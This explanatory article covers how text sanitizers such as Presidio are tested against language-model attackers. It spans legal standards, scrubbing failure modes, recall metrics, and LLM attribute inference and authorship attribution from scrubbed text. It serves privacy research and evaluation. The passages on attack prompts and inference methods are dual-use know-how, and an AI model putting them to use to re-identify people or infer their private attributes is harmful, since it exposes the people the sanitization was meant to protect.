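# Testing text sanitization and anonymization against language-model re-identification

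## What text sanitization is and how it is tested

Text sanitization means removing, masking, replacing, adding noise to or rewriting details in a text so that readers cannot learn who or what the text is about. Hospitals sanitize clinical notes before researchers see them, courts sanitize judgments before publishing them, and AI companies sanitize conversations before training models on them. Doing this by hand is slow. German courts, for example, still redact manually and publish only 2% of their rulings, according to Ochs and Habernal (2026) in *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques*.

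Software can sanitize text faster than people can, and the newest software for the job is the large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue and rewrite it. The same models are also good at guessing what a sanitizer removed. Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization*, treat this double role as a central theme of current research. A common way to test a sanitizer today is therefore to give its output to a language model and count what the model recovers.

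### One message, five treatments

Suppose a woman leaves a message with a supplier of animal feed. The person, the towns and the numbers here are all invented.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | This is Ruth Calder. I'm the only vet in Elmsworth, and I was still at school when the Berlin Wall came down. Ring me on 555-0142. |
| Redacted | This is . I'm the only vet in , and I was still at school when the Berlin Wall came down. Ring me on . |
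| Masked | This is XXXX. I'm the only vet in XXXX, and I was still at school when the Berlin Wall came down. Ring me on XXXX. |
| Category tags | This is [NAME]. I'm the only vet in [PLACE], and I was still at school when the Berlin Wall came down. Ring me on [PHONE]. |
| Pseudonymized | This is Joan Mercer. I'm the only vet in Dunmere, and I was still at school when the Berlin Wall came down. Ring me on 555-0178. |
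| Rewritten | Hello, I look after animals for a living in a small town. Please ring me back. |

Redaction deletes the details and damages the grammar. Masking replaces each detail with a meaningless placeholder that shows only where the detail was, while a category tag also shows what kind of detail is missing. Pseudonymization replaces the details with made-up substitutes, so the text reads as if it had not been changed. These definitions come from Ochs and Habernal, who deliberately depart from the legal meaning of pseudonymization. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a data holder who pseudonymizes to keep a key linking each substitute to the original, whereas Ochs and Habernal use the word for substitution without such a key.

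Rewriting removes the most identifying detail. In the example, it drops the Berlin Wall and the word "only", which all the other treatments left in. It also preserves the least utility, which is the readability, meaning or analytic value that survives sanitization. Somebody studying rural vets would learn very little from the last row. A sanitizer can also add noise, for instance by swapping words at random for others close in meaning. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes tools that do this among the twelve it compares.

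Real tools sanitize text less cleanly than the table shows. Ochs and Habernal ran a message they had invented through Presidio, a popular open-source sanitizer from Microsoft. Every treatment left the house number intact, and the masked email address still ended in "om".

### What an attacker can go after

Ruth Calder's name and phone number are direct identifiers, which identify a person on their own. Her occupation and town are quasi-identifiers, which identify a person only in combination. Together they identify Calder because she is the only vet in Elmsworth.

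An attacker is a person or model trying to recover the hidden information. Attribute inference means guessing a property that the text does not state. For example, anyone can work out from every version in the table except the rewritten one that the person is now roughly between 42 and 55, because they were at school when the Berlin Wall came down in November 1989. Span reconstruction means guessing the exact words that the sanitizer masked or replaced, such as "Elmsworth" behind the place tag. Re-identification means linking the text to Ruth Calder, perhaps through her practice's website.

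An attacker can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others. For example, an attacker can get her age right without knowing who she is. One who restores "Elmsworth" has almost identified her, even without the phone number. Someone who believes the details in the pseudonymized version will look for a vet in Dunmere and may identify the wrong woman.

### Linkage before language models

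Re-identification is much older than language models, and the early cases required only matching columns between datasets. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts for twenty dollars. It contained each voter's name, address, ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and sex. Many states collected and shared hospital records that omitted names but often included ZIP code, birth date and sex. Matching those three columns could link names to diagnoses. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?* describes how Sweeney used this method to find the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

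Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, examines how often ZIP code, sex and birth date identify a person. In Cambridge, two sexes, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birthdays make 2 × 5 × 36,500 = 365,000 possible combinations. The city had only 54,805 voters, so most of them are likely to have a combination that no other voter shares. From 1990 census data, Sweeney estimated that the three attributes probably single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million. The figure was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

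The 87% is probably too high, at least for later years. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the analysis on the 2000 census and got 63%. That is still a majority, so the argument holds. Using coarser details lowers the share far more. The US health department's (HHS) *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) cites an estimate that year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code single out about 0.04% of US residents.

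Film ratings can also identify people, though less obviously than birth dates and postcodes. In 2006 Netflix published the ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a competition. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) compared these ratings with reviews on the Internet Movie Database and identified the records of known users, along with their apparent political preferences. Their method worked even when some of what the attacker already knew was wrong. The case shows that a fixed list of quasi-identifiers is unreliable for sanitizing text, since few people would have thought to include film ratings on one.

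The standard remedy for tables was k-anonymity, which requires each record to share its quasi-identifier values with at least k − 1 other records. An attacker who knows all those values is then left with at least k candidates. Data holders achieve this by generalizing values (an age band instead of an age) and suppressing problematic ones. England's health service sets k at five for publishing health data. But if all five candidates have the same illness, the attacker learns the illness without knowing which record is the target's. Tables with very many columns are also hard to protect.

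Free text fits this scheme badly because it has no columns and nobody has settled in advance which details count. The idea of counting candidates still applies. The anonymity set is everyone in the world at large, not just in the dataset, who fits everything the attacker has inferred. HHS gives the example of a dataset with only one 25-year-old man from a region where five such men live. He is unique in the dataset, but four other men in the region fit the same description.

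### The standards a test answers to

The GDPR applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the regulation, the data holder should consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, whether by the holder or by another person. That likelihood depends on factors such as cost, time and available technology. Anonymous text can therefore become personal data when an attack becomes cheap, even if the text itself hasn't changed.

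The newest official interpretation of anonymisation is the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Public consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB takes identifying people to mean distinguishing them from others so that they could be treated differently, which doesn't require a name. For example, "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" may be enough to identify someone on a given street. For data to count as anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero.

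The draft has three criteria. No Record Isolation means that no unique combination of values belongs to one person. No Linkage concerns matching records with data about the same person held elsewhere. No Inference means that nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual. Data that meets all three is anonymous. If it fails any of them, the holder must analyse it further before deciding whether it is anonymous. Free text of any length will nearly always fail No Record Isolation because two people rarely write the same things, so the decision for text will usually depend on the further analysis.

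The EDPB expects AI agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to further cut the time and cost of re-identification. It also cautions data holders against relying on attackers' "lack of motivation". However, it does not count a lucky guess as a successful attack, such as when an attacker infers everyone's salary and gets one right but cannot tell which one.

The draft also follows the EU's Court of Justice in treating anonymity as relative to whoever holds the data. A hospital's excerpts can be personal data for the hospital and anonymous for an independent research institute that cannot identify the patients. This makes anonymity considerably easier to achieve when sanitizing text. Ochs and Habernal describe an earlier study by Weitzenboeck and colleagues, who took the strictest reading of the GDPR and assumed an adversary who already had the original court documents.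 They had to redact the text until it was useless to protect it against that adversary.

American health law works differently. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the part of the federal code that implements the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), gives a hospital two ways to de-identify patient data. The first, known as Safe Harbor, is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, most places smaller than a state, all dates more exact than a year, and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient. The second is to have a qualified expert determine, and document, that the risk of an "anticipated recipient" identifying anyone is "very small".

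If Ruth Calder's message were in a patient record, Safe Harbor would require removing her name, town and phone number, but probably not her profession or her schooldays. HHS applies the list of identifiers to free text as well as database columns, and it expects some judgement. A hospital that knows a record describes a "former president of the State University", for example, must remove that phrase. But HHS says that knowing about published re-identification studies is not, by itself, actual knowledge that a patient could be identified. A hospital can therefore keep relying on the list after reading that a language model has re-identified patients from scrubbed notes, so attack tests matter mainly for the expert determination route.

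The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), comes closest to prescribing an attack. Its *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* requires data holders to apply a "motivated intruder" test. They imagine a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and is willing to ask people for information. For high-value data, they should also imagine an intruder with specialist skills or criminal methods.

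The ICO adopted this guidance on 28 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office adopted guidance on anonymisation techniques for data protection*. It has been under review since a new data act passed that June. The guidance lists "AI tools, such as generative AI chatbot tools" among the obvious sources an intruder may use, alongside genealogy websites and press archives. This is milder than the description by Krčo and colleagues, who write that it specifically requires data holders to consider the risk from language models. Still, the test is compulsory, and a holder who left chatbots out of it would find that hard to justify.

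### The six parts of a test

Any test of a sanitizer has six parts: the secret, the sanitized text, the attacker, the attacker's outside knowledge, the score and the pass threshold. Changing any one of them can turn a pass into a fail, as the tagged version of Ruth Calder's message shows.

Take the secret first. If the aim is to hide who she is, the tags do quite well, because a great many towns have a single vet. If the aim is to hide her age, they fail at once. (With a percept filter, a component that removes or simplifies information before it reaches an AI system, the secret may not concern a person at all.)

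The amount of sanitized text an attacker has matters as much. One tagged message gives away little, but fifty from the same sender might mention a river, a bad winter and a daughter at university, and each detail shrinks the anonymity set. A test that gives the attacker only one message at a time misses this effect.

Testing against a weak attacker makes any sanitizer look effective. For example, a program that searches for names and numbers would miss a mention of the Berlin Wall, from which a language model can immediately infer a person's age range.

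Whether a clue identifies someone depends on outside knowledge. According to HHS guidance, linkage requires data that distinguishes a person, a second source that contains names, and a way to match the two. The risk can depend on the price of the second source. At the time of the guidance, the voter register was free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same file was riskier in North Carolina. A test can overstate the risk if the attacker has already seen the original message, because it will restore "Elmsworth" without inferring anything. Ochs and Habernal suspect that this explains much of the success of published attacks.

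Many evaluations score a sanitizer by recall, the share of marked identifiers it removed. The tagged message scores 100% on the name, the place and the phone number, but it still contains the age clue. Krčo and colleagues object that recall gives every detail equal weight, so a tool can score well by deleting people's sex while missing their birth dates. They instead score the risk of re-identification, which is 1 if the attacker recovers any direct identifier. Otherwise, they use US population statistics to estimate how likely the recovered quasi-identifiers are to lead to the right person.

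The law gives testers the least help in setting a threshold for acceptable re-identification risk. The EDPB's term is "insignificant", the ICO's is "sufficiently remote" and HIPAA's is "very small", and HHS states that no number universally meets the HIPAA standard. Testers have to choose their own threshold, and Krčo and colleagues use five, borrowed from k-anonymity. Whatever the threshold, an average can hide the people who remain exposed. A sanitizer that protects 99% of 10,000 patients leaves 100 exposed, and the EDPB's draft counts a dataset as anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it.

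## What named-entity scrubbing removes and what it leaves

Named-entity scrubbing is the usual way to sanitize text in industry. A scrubber detects stretches of text (spans) such as names, places, dates and numbers, and masks or replaces them. It leaves everything else as the author wrote it, which keeps the software fast but also causes most of the remaining re-identification risk.

### How a scrubber works

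Presidio, the tool that left a house number in Ochs and Habernal's test message, is convenient to examine because its developers document each step. According to Microsoft Presidio's *Presidio Analyzer*, the tool first runs a set of recognizers over the text, each detecting one or more types of detail.

The simplest recognizers are word lists and pattern rules. A word list might contain titles such as "Mr." and "Dr.", an example from Microsoft Presidio. A pattern rule describes the shape of a string, such as three digits, a hyphen and four more digits for a phone number. It can include a check, such as validating a credit card number's checksum. Names and towns have no fixed shape, so Presidio finds them with an entity model, a machine-learning model that labels words as people, places or other categories based on how they are used in the sentence. The default model is from spaCy, an open-source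 language-processing library.

Each recognizer returns the type of detail it found, where the detail starts and ends in the text, and a confidence score. In an example from Microsoft Presidio, a rule for numbers finds "510" in the sentence "I live in 510 Broad st." and gives it a score of 0.5. A later step checks the neighbouring words and can raise a score, for instance when digits follow the word "phone".

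Microsoft Presidio then drops any detection that scores below a confidence cut-off. The default cut-off is zero, which keeps every detection. NVIDIA, which offers Presidio as a filter on text entering and leaving language models, sets the default at 0.2 and gives an example configuration with 0.6. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but lets more real identifiers through. At 0.6, the number rule would not remove the 510 in Broad Street.

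In the last step, Microsoft Presidio replaces the span with a category tag by default. Users can also choose to delete the span, encrypt it or hash it, which means turning it into a fixed string of characters.

In Ruth Calder's message, a pattern rule can catch the phone number and the entity model can catch her name and the town. Nothing in the pipeline covers being the only vet there. A user could write a recognizer for that, but would have to think of it first. The developers don't pretend otherwise: "No de-identification system is perfect" is the opening line of Microsoft Presidio's *Evaluating PII detection with Presidio*, which advises users to measure errors on their own data. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.)

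### Four ways to fail

Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, ran Presidio on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Presidio missed every case number, and a case number is enough to look up the applicant. A general-purpose entity model did much better, partly because its category for plain numbers happened to fit the case numbers. It would have missed them if they had contained letters.

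**Non-standard spellings.** If Ruth Calder had written her number as "five five five, oh one four two", a rule that looks for digits would not match it. Microsoft Presidio has instructions for writing separate logic to detect numbers spelled out as words. Misspelled names seem to be less of a problem, since an entity model can also use the surrounding words. In *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026), most of the eleven detectors still caught the city of Ciudad Real when it was misspelled as "Cuidad Real" in a Spanish clinical record. One misspelled city is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether detectors would catch deliberate misspellings.

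If a scrubber masks only three of the four mentions of a person's name in a judgment, the fourth still reveals it. A mention is easy to miss when the form of the name changes, say from "John Howard" to "Mr. J. Howard". Some newer tools add a repair step. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026), for example, describes a step that runs after the detector and treats repeated information consistently within a document. Exact repeats are easy to repair, but variants are harder because the software must first match them to the same person.

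**Clues that are not entities.** *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) discusses an online comment whose writer finds "this left shark thing" hilarious and walked by to see it live after final exams. "Left shark" was a dancer in a shark costume at the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so an informed reader or a language model can infer that the writer lived there. Lowering the scrubber's cut-off would not help, because the comment contains no place name to detect.

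Better engineering can reduce the first three failures. The left shark comment is a different problem because the scrubber would be working as intended.

### Token recall and entity recall

Pilán and colleagues built their benchmark to measure such failures. It contains 1,268 English-language court judgments in which human annotators marked the text a sanitizer should mask to hide the applicant's identity. They did not limit themselves to fixed categories such as names and dates, and they linked different mentions of the same person or thing.

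Token recall is the older measure. A token is a word or a piece of one:

token recall = identifier tokens the tool masked ÷ identifier tokens the annotators marked

Entity recall is stricter, because an entity counts only if the tool has masked every mention of it in the document:

entity recall = entities with every mention masked ÷ entities the annotators marked

If a person's name appears four times, masking three of the mentions gives a token recall of 75% if the mentions are equally long, but an entity recall of zero. Pilán and colleagues calculate entity recall separately for direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers. They also add up the counts over all annotators, so missing an entity that every annotator marked lowers recall more than missing one that only one annotator marked.

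The split affects their results considerably. Precision, in the last column, is the share of masked tokens that the annotators agreed should be masked.

| Tool | Token recall | Entity recall, direct identifiers | Entity recall, quasi-identifiers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, default | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Presidio, also masking organizations | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
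| General entity model | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.44 |

Presidio fully hid fewer than half of the direct identifiers, despite a token recall of 0.71. That figure also covers quasi-identifiers, which dominate it because they are much more common. Masking organizations as well raised token recall but hid no more of the direct identifiers, and precision fell sharply. The entity model hid far more than Presidio, but more than half of what it masked did not need to be masked.

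Entity recall still depends on what annotators mark and how they group it. Staab and colleagues give the example "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released. Now I am 25". If a scrubber masks only one of the two statements, its token recall is about one half, but a reader can still work out the writer's age. If it masks the first, the age is still stated. If it masks the second, the reader can calculate the age to within a year from the iPhone's release in 2007 and the date of the comment.

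Entity recall would correctly be zero here if an annotator had linked the two statements as mentions of one fact. If the annotator had treated them as separate facts, it would again be one half. Staab and colleagues therefore propose ignoring the spans and asking a language model for the author's age, giving the sanitizer credit only if the model can no longer infer it.

### How well detectors find spans now

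The benchmark results above are from 2022, and detectors have improved since. *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 models on 200 documents, including tax forms, discharge summaries and server logs. About half of the documents are real and half are synthetic.

Their annotators sorted the text into three classes. A tool must redact mandatory items, such as a password. Contextual items may or may not be sensitive, depending on who is reading and why. The rest is safe to leave. The R-Score is the number of mandatory items covered, divided by the sum of all mandatory items and the penalties for unnecessary or untidy redaction. If a document has four mandatory items and a tool covers three of them but also masks part of one harmless phrase, it scores 3 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.6.

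The best general-purpose language model averaged 0.71. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model made for this job, averaged 0.58, and the best model from GLiNER, a popular family of small entity detectors, averaged 0.47. Scores varied a lot by document type. Privacy Filter, for example, scored 0.78 on legal documents and 0.23 on logs. Stronger general-purpose models have come out since the test, so the best one available today would probably score above 0.71.

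Brynjólfsson and colleagues also asked 85 people to redact a sample of the documents. Their pooled decisions scored 0.77, while the best model scored 0.81 on the same sample. So models now do at least as well as educated non-experts on this task. I would not read too much into the margin, since the people lost points mainly for redacting too much or too untidily, which is fairly forgivable when the aim is privacy.

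Participants redacted 89% of the mandatory items and left 94% of the safe text alone, but they redacted only 48% of the contextual items. Some redacted nearly all of the contextual items and others hardly any. Many quasi-identifiers fall in this class, and whether a tool removes them normally has no effect on its R-Score. Brynjólfsson and colleagues also assume an adversary who cannot gather further information from outside sources. A high score therefore means that a tool is good at finding passwords, account numbers and similar items, but the tool could still leave Ruth Calder's profession in every message she sent.

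### Matching scrubbed records to outside facts

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues gave the adversary that outside information in *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025). They used patient descriptions from US medical licensing exam questions (the MedQA dataset) and real conversations with ChatGPT (the WildChat dataset).

In their illustration, the attacker knows that a woman goes to a book club, lost her job as a physical therapist three months ago, and sleeps in. The sanitized dataset has a record of a young person who attends a weekly social gathering, recently lost their employment, and sleeps in each morning. The attacker can match the two and learn from the rest of the record that she is depressed, has gained weight, and has started using marijuana.

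The test has two stages. In the linking stage, a language model splits each original record into claims, each containing one piece of information. The attacker receives three randomly chosen claims, reworded because somebody who knows a patient is unlikely to know the exact phrasing of the notes. A retriever, a program that searches by meaning, looks for each claim separately among the claims in the sanitized records. The attacker then selects the record with the most matches.

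Xin and colleagues then score semantic leakage, meaning leakage of content regardless of wording. Another language model compares the linked record with the original, claim by claim. It rates each original claim five times on a three-point scale, from identical information to no support, and the most common rating is used. Xin and colleagues rescale the average to run from 0, where everything survived, to 1, where nothing did. They checked the model's ratings against their own on 580 claims and found a correlation above 0.9.

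Microsoft Azure's commercial PII scrubber scored 0.26 on MedQA, which is the source of the headline finding that 74% of the information remained exposed. The table compares it with some of the alternatives and shows how well a model could still answer the exam questions from the sanitized descriptions.

| Treatment of MedQA records | Semantic distance (higher is more private) | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
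| None | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Azure PII tool | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Language model removes details and paraphrases | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial anonymization | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Synthetic records | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Synthetic records with differential privacy | 0.92 | 0.41 |

The first row is the baseline for the second. Even untouched text scores 0.15, partly because the retriever sometimes picks the wrong record. By the same arithmetic, 85% of the information is exposed without sanitization, and the Azure tool reduced that by 11 percentage points. Both scores were the same on WildChat as on MedQA.

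This measure makes scrubbing look worse than it is because it counts every claim in the record as private, including lab results and normal findings. Scrubbers aren't supposed to remove those, and hospitals sharing notes for research want to keep them. Differential privacy (last row), which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the output, hid nearly everything, including these details, and the model then did worse on the exam than it did with no patient description (0.44).

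The linking rate is closer than the 74% figure to the share of patients the attacker identified. With three random facts, the attacker found the right record 79% of the time after the Azure tool had run, against 92% on untouched text. The rate was 62% with the first three claims in a record, typically the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and 82% with the last three, often lab results. A neighbour is much more likely to know the first kind of fact. The attacker also knows from the start that the patient is in the dataset, which a real attacker may not. Still, 62% is a very high rate for text that has been through a commercial scrubber.

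Xin and colleagues also show that a word-matching test can mislead. When they repeated the linking and scoring by word overlap, the Azure tool got 0.73 out of 1 for privacy, only slightly more than the 0.71 for untouched text. A correctly linked untouched record would score zero, so the word matcher must have picked the wrong record most of the time.

### Thirteen detectors on German clinical letters

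More recently, Maier (2026) was much more optimistic, writing in a 12 October post, *The Text Beside the Image*, that with a large enough set of detectors "pseudonymising clinical free text has become very safe". The evidence is in a September preprint of the same name by Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026).

They ran fifteen detectors, including Presidio, two clinical tools and eight language models, on four collections of text. Their recommended combination uses thirteen of these and replaces a span if any one of them flags it. The other two were extremely slow and added nothing. On 400 German hospital discharge letters, the combination left only one of 2,800 mentions of people in clear text, but it also altered about 13% of the ordinary text.

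Combining detectors in this way works for names, and the best evidence comes from the emails of the energy company Enron. The same people recur across thousands of these messages, so an attacker can try to identify a person from the words that tend to surround their name. This attack ranked the right person first 72% of the time on the original emails. After replacement, it succeeded 0.9% of the time, or 3.9% when the attacker could train on labelled examples. When Maier and colleagues required two detectors to agree before replacing anything, the number of names left in clear text rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained attack succeeded about five times as often. Maier therefore advises readers to "spend on recall, not on cleverer replacement". That is good advice, but the full combination also altered more than a third of the ordinary text in the emails.

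The result for the clinical letters depended on several conditions that a hospital may not share:

- The names were artificial. The letters had already gone through de-identification, and the researchers inserted new names to have something to detect. Real letters are likely to be messier.
- The patients were hard to link even before any replacement. The attack on surrounding words succeeded only 2.7% of the time on the unmodified letters, because more than half of the people appear in just one document and discharge letters describe everyone in much the same terms. As Maier and colleagues acknowledge, the near-zero rate afterwards reflects the collection more than the protection.
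- The letters were not public. In another attack, a language model had to pick the right name from a shortlist of ten. It did no better than chance on the letters. On the public court judgments it managed 34% when category tags replaced the names and 11% when invented names did, probably because it remembered the cases.
- The headline figure covers only people. Counting the other types of identifier that the system was meant to replace, 9.5% of the letters still contained something.

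The American study by Xin and colleagues and the German study by Maier and colleagues were protecting different things, so their results don't really contradict each other. A letter stripped of every name but with its whole medical history intact would score almost perfectly in the German study and badly in the American one. None of the attackers in the German study knew anything about a patient's life or illness from outside the released text, so the study doesn't show how well the letters would protect patients from someone who did.

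Dates are the most obvious way for such a person to identify a patient. They made up 85% of the identifier tokens in the German letters, but Maier and colleagues deliberately left them in and did not score them. Anyone who knows which day a colleague went into hospital could search the letters for that date. Maier and colleagues recognize the risk and recommend shifting the dates before releasing letters like these.

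## Attackers that infer personal attributes

In an attribute-inference test, a language model guesses a writer's age, job, home and similar details from the sanitized text. The attack needs no training data and little skill, because the same prompt works on almost any text.

### How the attack works

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines the attack formally. The attacker adds fixed instructions to the text and gives both to a ready-made model, which returns a value for each attribute on a list. The attacker can improve the instructions but not retrain the model. Success is the share of inferred values that are correct.

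The standard instructions for the attacking model come from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) and are reused in RAT-Bench (Krčo and colleagues). They cast the model as an expert investigator playing a "guessing game" and list one person's comments with their dates. The model must reason step by step about the content and language of the comments, then give its three best guesses for each attribute, in order. For some attributes, such as sex and income, it chooses from a list of options. In other versions, the model must also state how certain it is.

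Take this invented comment:

> Took the early ferry home with two dogs and a very cross ram. Forty lambings in a fortnight! I could do that at 25, but not now, with my eldest sitting her Highers.

A capable model might answer like this:

| Attribute | Reasoning | Guesses, best first | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Highers are Scottish school exams, and the writer takes a ferry home | A Scottish island; the Scottish west coast; Glasgow | 0.9 |
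| Age | Pupils usually sit Highers at 16 or 17, so a parent is probably in their forties | 45; 50; 38 | 0.6 |
| Occupation | Forty lambings is too many for a hobby | Sheep farmer; vet; farm worker | 0.7 |
| Sex | No direct clue, but more farmers are men | Male; female | 0.6 |

A scrubber might mask "25" and "a fortnight", but it would have no reason to mask "Highers", which is the best clue to both location and age.

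### Real Reddit profiles and a synthetic substitute

Staab and colleagues tried the attack on 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They labelled eight attributes themselves: age, sex, location, place of birth, occupation, education, income and relationship status. They also rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard it was to work out. Unlike the models, they could see which Reddit forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest labels.

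GPT-4, the best of nine models, got 85.5% of the labels right on its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. Its first-guess accuracy ranged from 98% for sex to 63% for income. The labelling took two people a total of 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took under half an hour and cost about $20.

The answer key consisted of the labellers' inferences, which the Reddit users never confirmed. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. When two labellers were both fairly certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, or 90%, so GPT-4 was already close to the highest score measurable with this key. Sex was the easiest attribute to infer and made up about a quarter of the labels, which raised the average. Weighting the eight attributes equally gives 81%.

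Scrubbing the comments with Microsoft Azure's tool lowered GPT-4's accuracy on location only from about 86% to 55%, even though the tool had removed the place names it detected. The tool mostly protected facts that people had stated outright. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest labels, but only from 78% to 64% at the middle level of difficulty.

Staab and colleagues kept the Reddit data private, so other researchers could not repeat the test. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public substitute called SynthPAI. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles of invented people, and language-model agents played those people in 103 Reddit-style discussions, producing 7,823 comments. The agents were told to reflect their profiles without stating the attributes. GPT-4 labelled what a reader could infer from each comment, a human checked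 the labels, and the researchers kept those that matched the original profile.

Forty participants judged 79% of the synthetic comments to be real, compared with 83% of the real ones. GPT-4 was again the most accurate at inferring personal attributes, this time among 18 models, with 76% accuracy. Yukhymenko and colleagues think this is lower than its accuracy on real comments partly because real people sometimes state their age or income, which the agents writing the synthetic comments were told not to do.

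GPT-4 wrote SynthPAI's profiles and drafted its labels before being tested on them, which may have favoured it. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that the synthetic users write fewer and shorter posts than real Reddit users, so an attacker has less to combine. Both sets of results are for models from 2023 and 2024. Yukhymenko and colleagues found that more capable models were better at the attack, so current models probably do better, but the newest evidence comes from narrower tests.

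### What counts as a correct guess

Suppose the person on the ferry is a 41-year-old woman who works as a vet in Orkney. The model's answers above could score nothing or full marks, depending on the rules:

| Attribute | Strict marking | Lenient marking |
|---|---|---|
| Age: 45 | Wrong if the guess must be within three years | Right if it may be five years out |
| Location: a Scottish island | Less precise than Orkney, so not counted | Right at the level of the country |
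| Occupation: farmer, then vet | Wrong on the first guess | Right within three guesses |
| Sex: male, then female | Wrong on the first guess | Right within two guesses |

All of these rules resemble ones in published tests. Staab and colleagues accept an age within five years. They put answers such as "Ohio" for "Cleveland, Ohio" in a separate "less precise" category, which they exclude from their main accuracy figure. *AccretionLink* (2026) sorts the ages in SynthPAI into five bands and merges the two highest income levels. Under its age bands, a guess of 25 counts as correct for a 34-year-old, but a guess of 35 does not.

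Attributes with few possible values inflate scores for the top three guesses, including GPT-4's 95.2%. A model that lists both sexes cannot be wrong about sex, and three guesses cover three of the four options for relationship status.

A single location score can also obscure whether the attacker found someone's city or only their country, the difference that matters most for privacy. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab and colleagues split the location labels by precision. After Azure scrubbed the text, GPT-4 still got 59% of the country labels right, but only 25% of the city labels. Knowing someone's country leaves an anonymity set of millions, so the city figure is usually more important.

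Models also infer age more accurately when they are given options. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short exam answers about happiness, written by students aged 17, 28 and 45. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 placed the 17-year-old correctly in 33 of 36 trials when matching the answers to those ages, but came within three years in 26% of trials when estimating the age without options. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 50% with options to 17% without them. These drops on the same text show how much the options helped, though three texts are too few to establish how well models guess ages in general.

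### Writing style

A scrubber also leaves a person's writing style almost untouched, and style sometimes reveals an attribute directly. One example in *Beyond Memorization* never mentions Singapore, but its slang and the sentence endings "la" and "leh" point there, as does a remark about having once been part of Malaysia.

Writing style can also help identify a person. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on each of eight authors' books, one model per author. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also supported attributing the fifteenth Oz book, originally published under L. Frank Baum's name, to Ruth Plumly Thompson. Both wrote about Oz, so the setting alone is unlikely to explain the result.

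The largest current models don't need that training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models to name the author of a single text without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model could not have remembered them. It also gave the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

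Some of this success must come from content, since reviews and Reddit comments show what their writers know and care about. Scrubbing removes little of that either, so the distinction hardly matters to a tester.

The attack works better when the model was trained on more of a person's writing. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, but of under 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. A patient who has never published anything is therefore much less at risk than an academic or a frequent Reddit user. For people who have published a lot, deleting old posts doesn't remove them from existing models, and Desai and colleagues found that having an AI rewrite the text helps only partly.

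### Evidence and stereotype

In the ferry example, the model guessed the writer's sex from their apparent job. Staab and colleagues describe a similar problem with comments about which shade of lipstick someone likes to wear. The sanitizer had removed every mention of the writer's sex, but the model still guessed "female" from the topic and was right. Staab and colleagues leave open whether the sanitizer failed.

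Models readily assume gender from stereotypes. *ProText* (2026) found that when a text contained no clue to gender, models tended to introduce "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), stereotyped cues led every model tested to assume genders for users that contradicted what the users had said about themselves.

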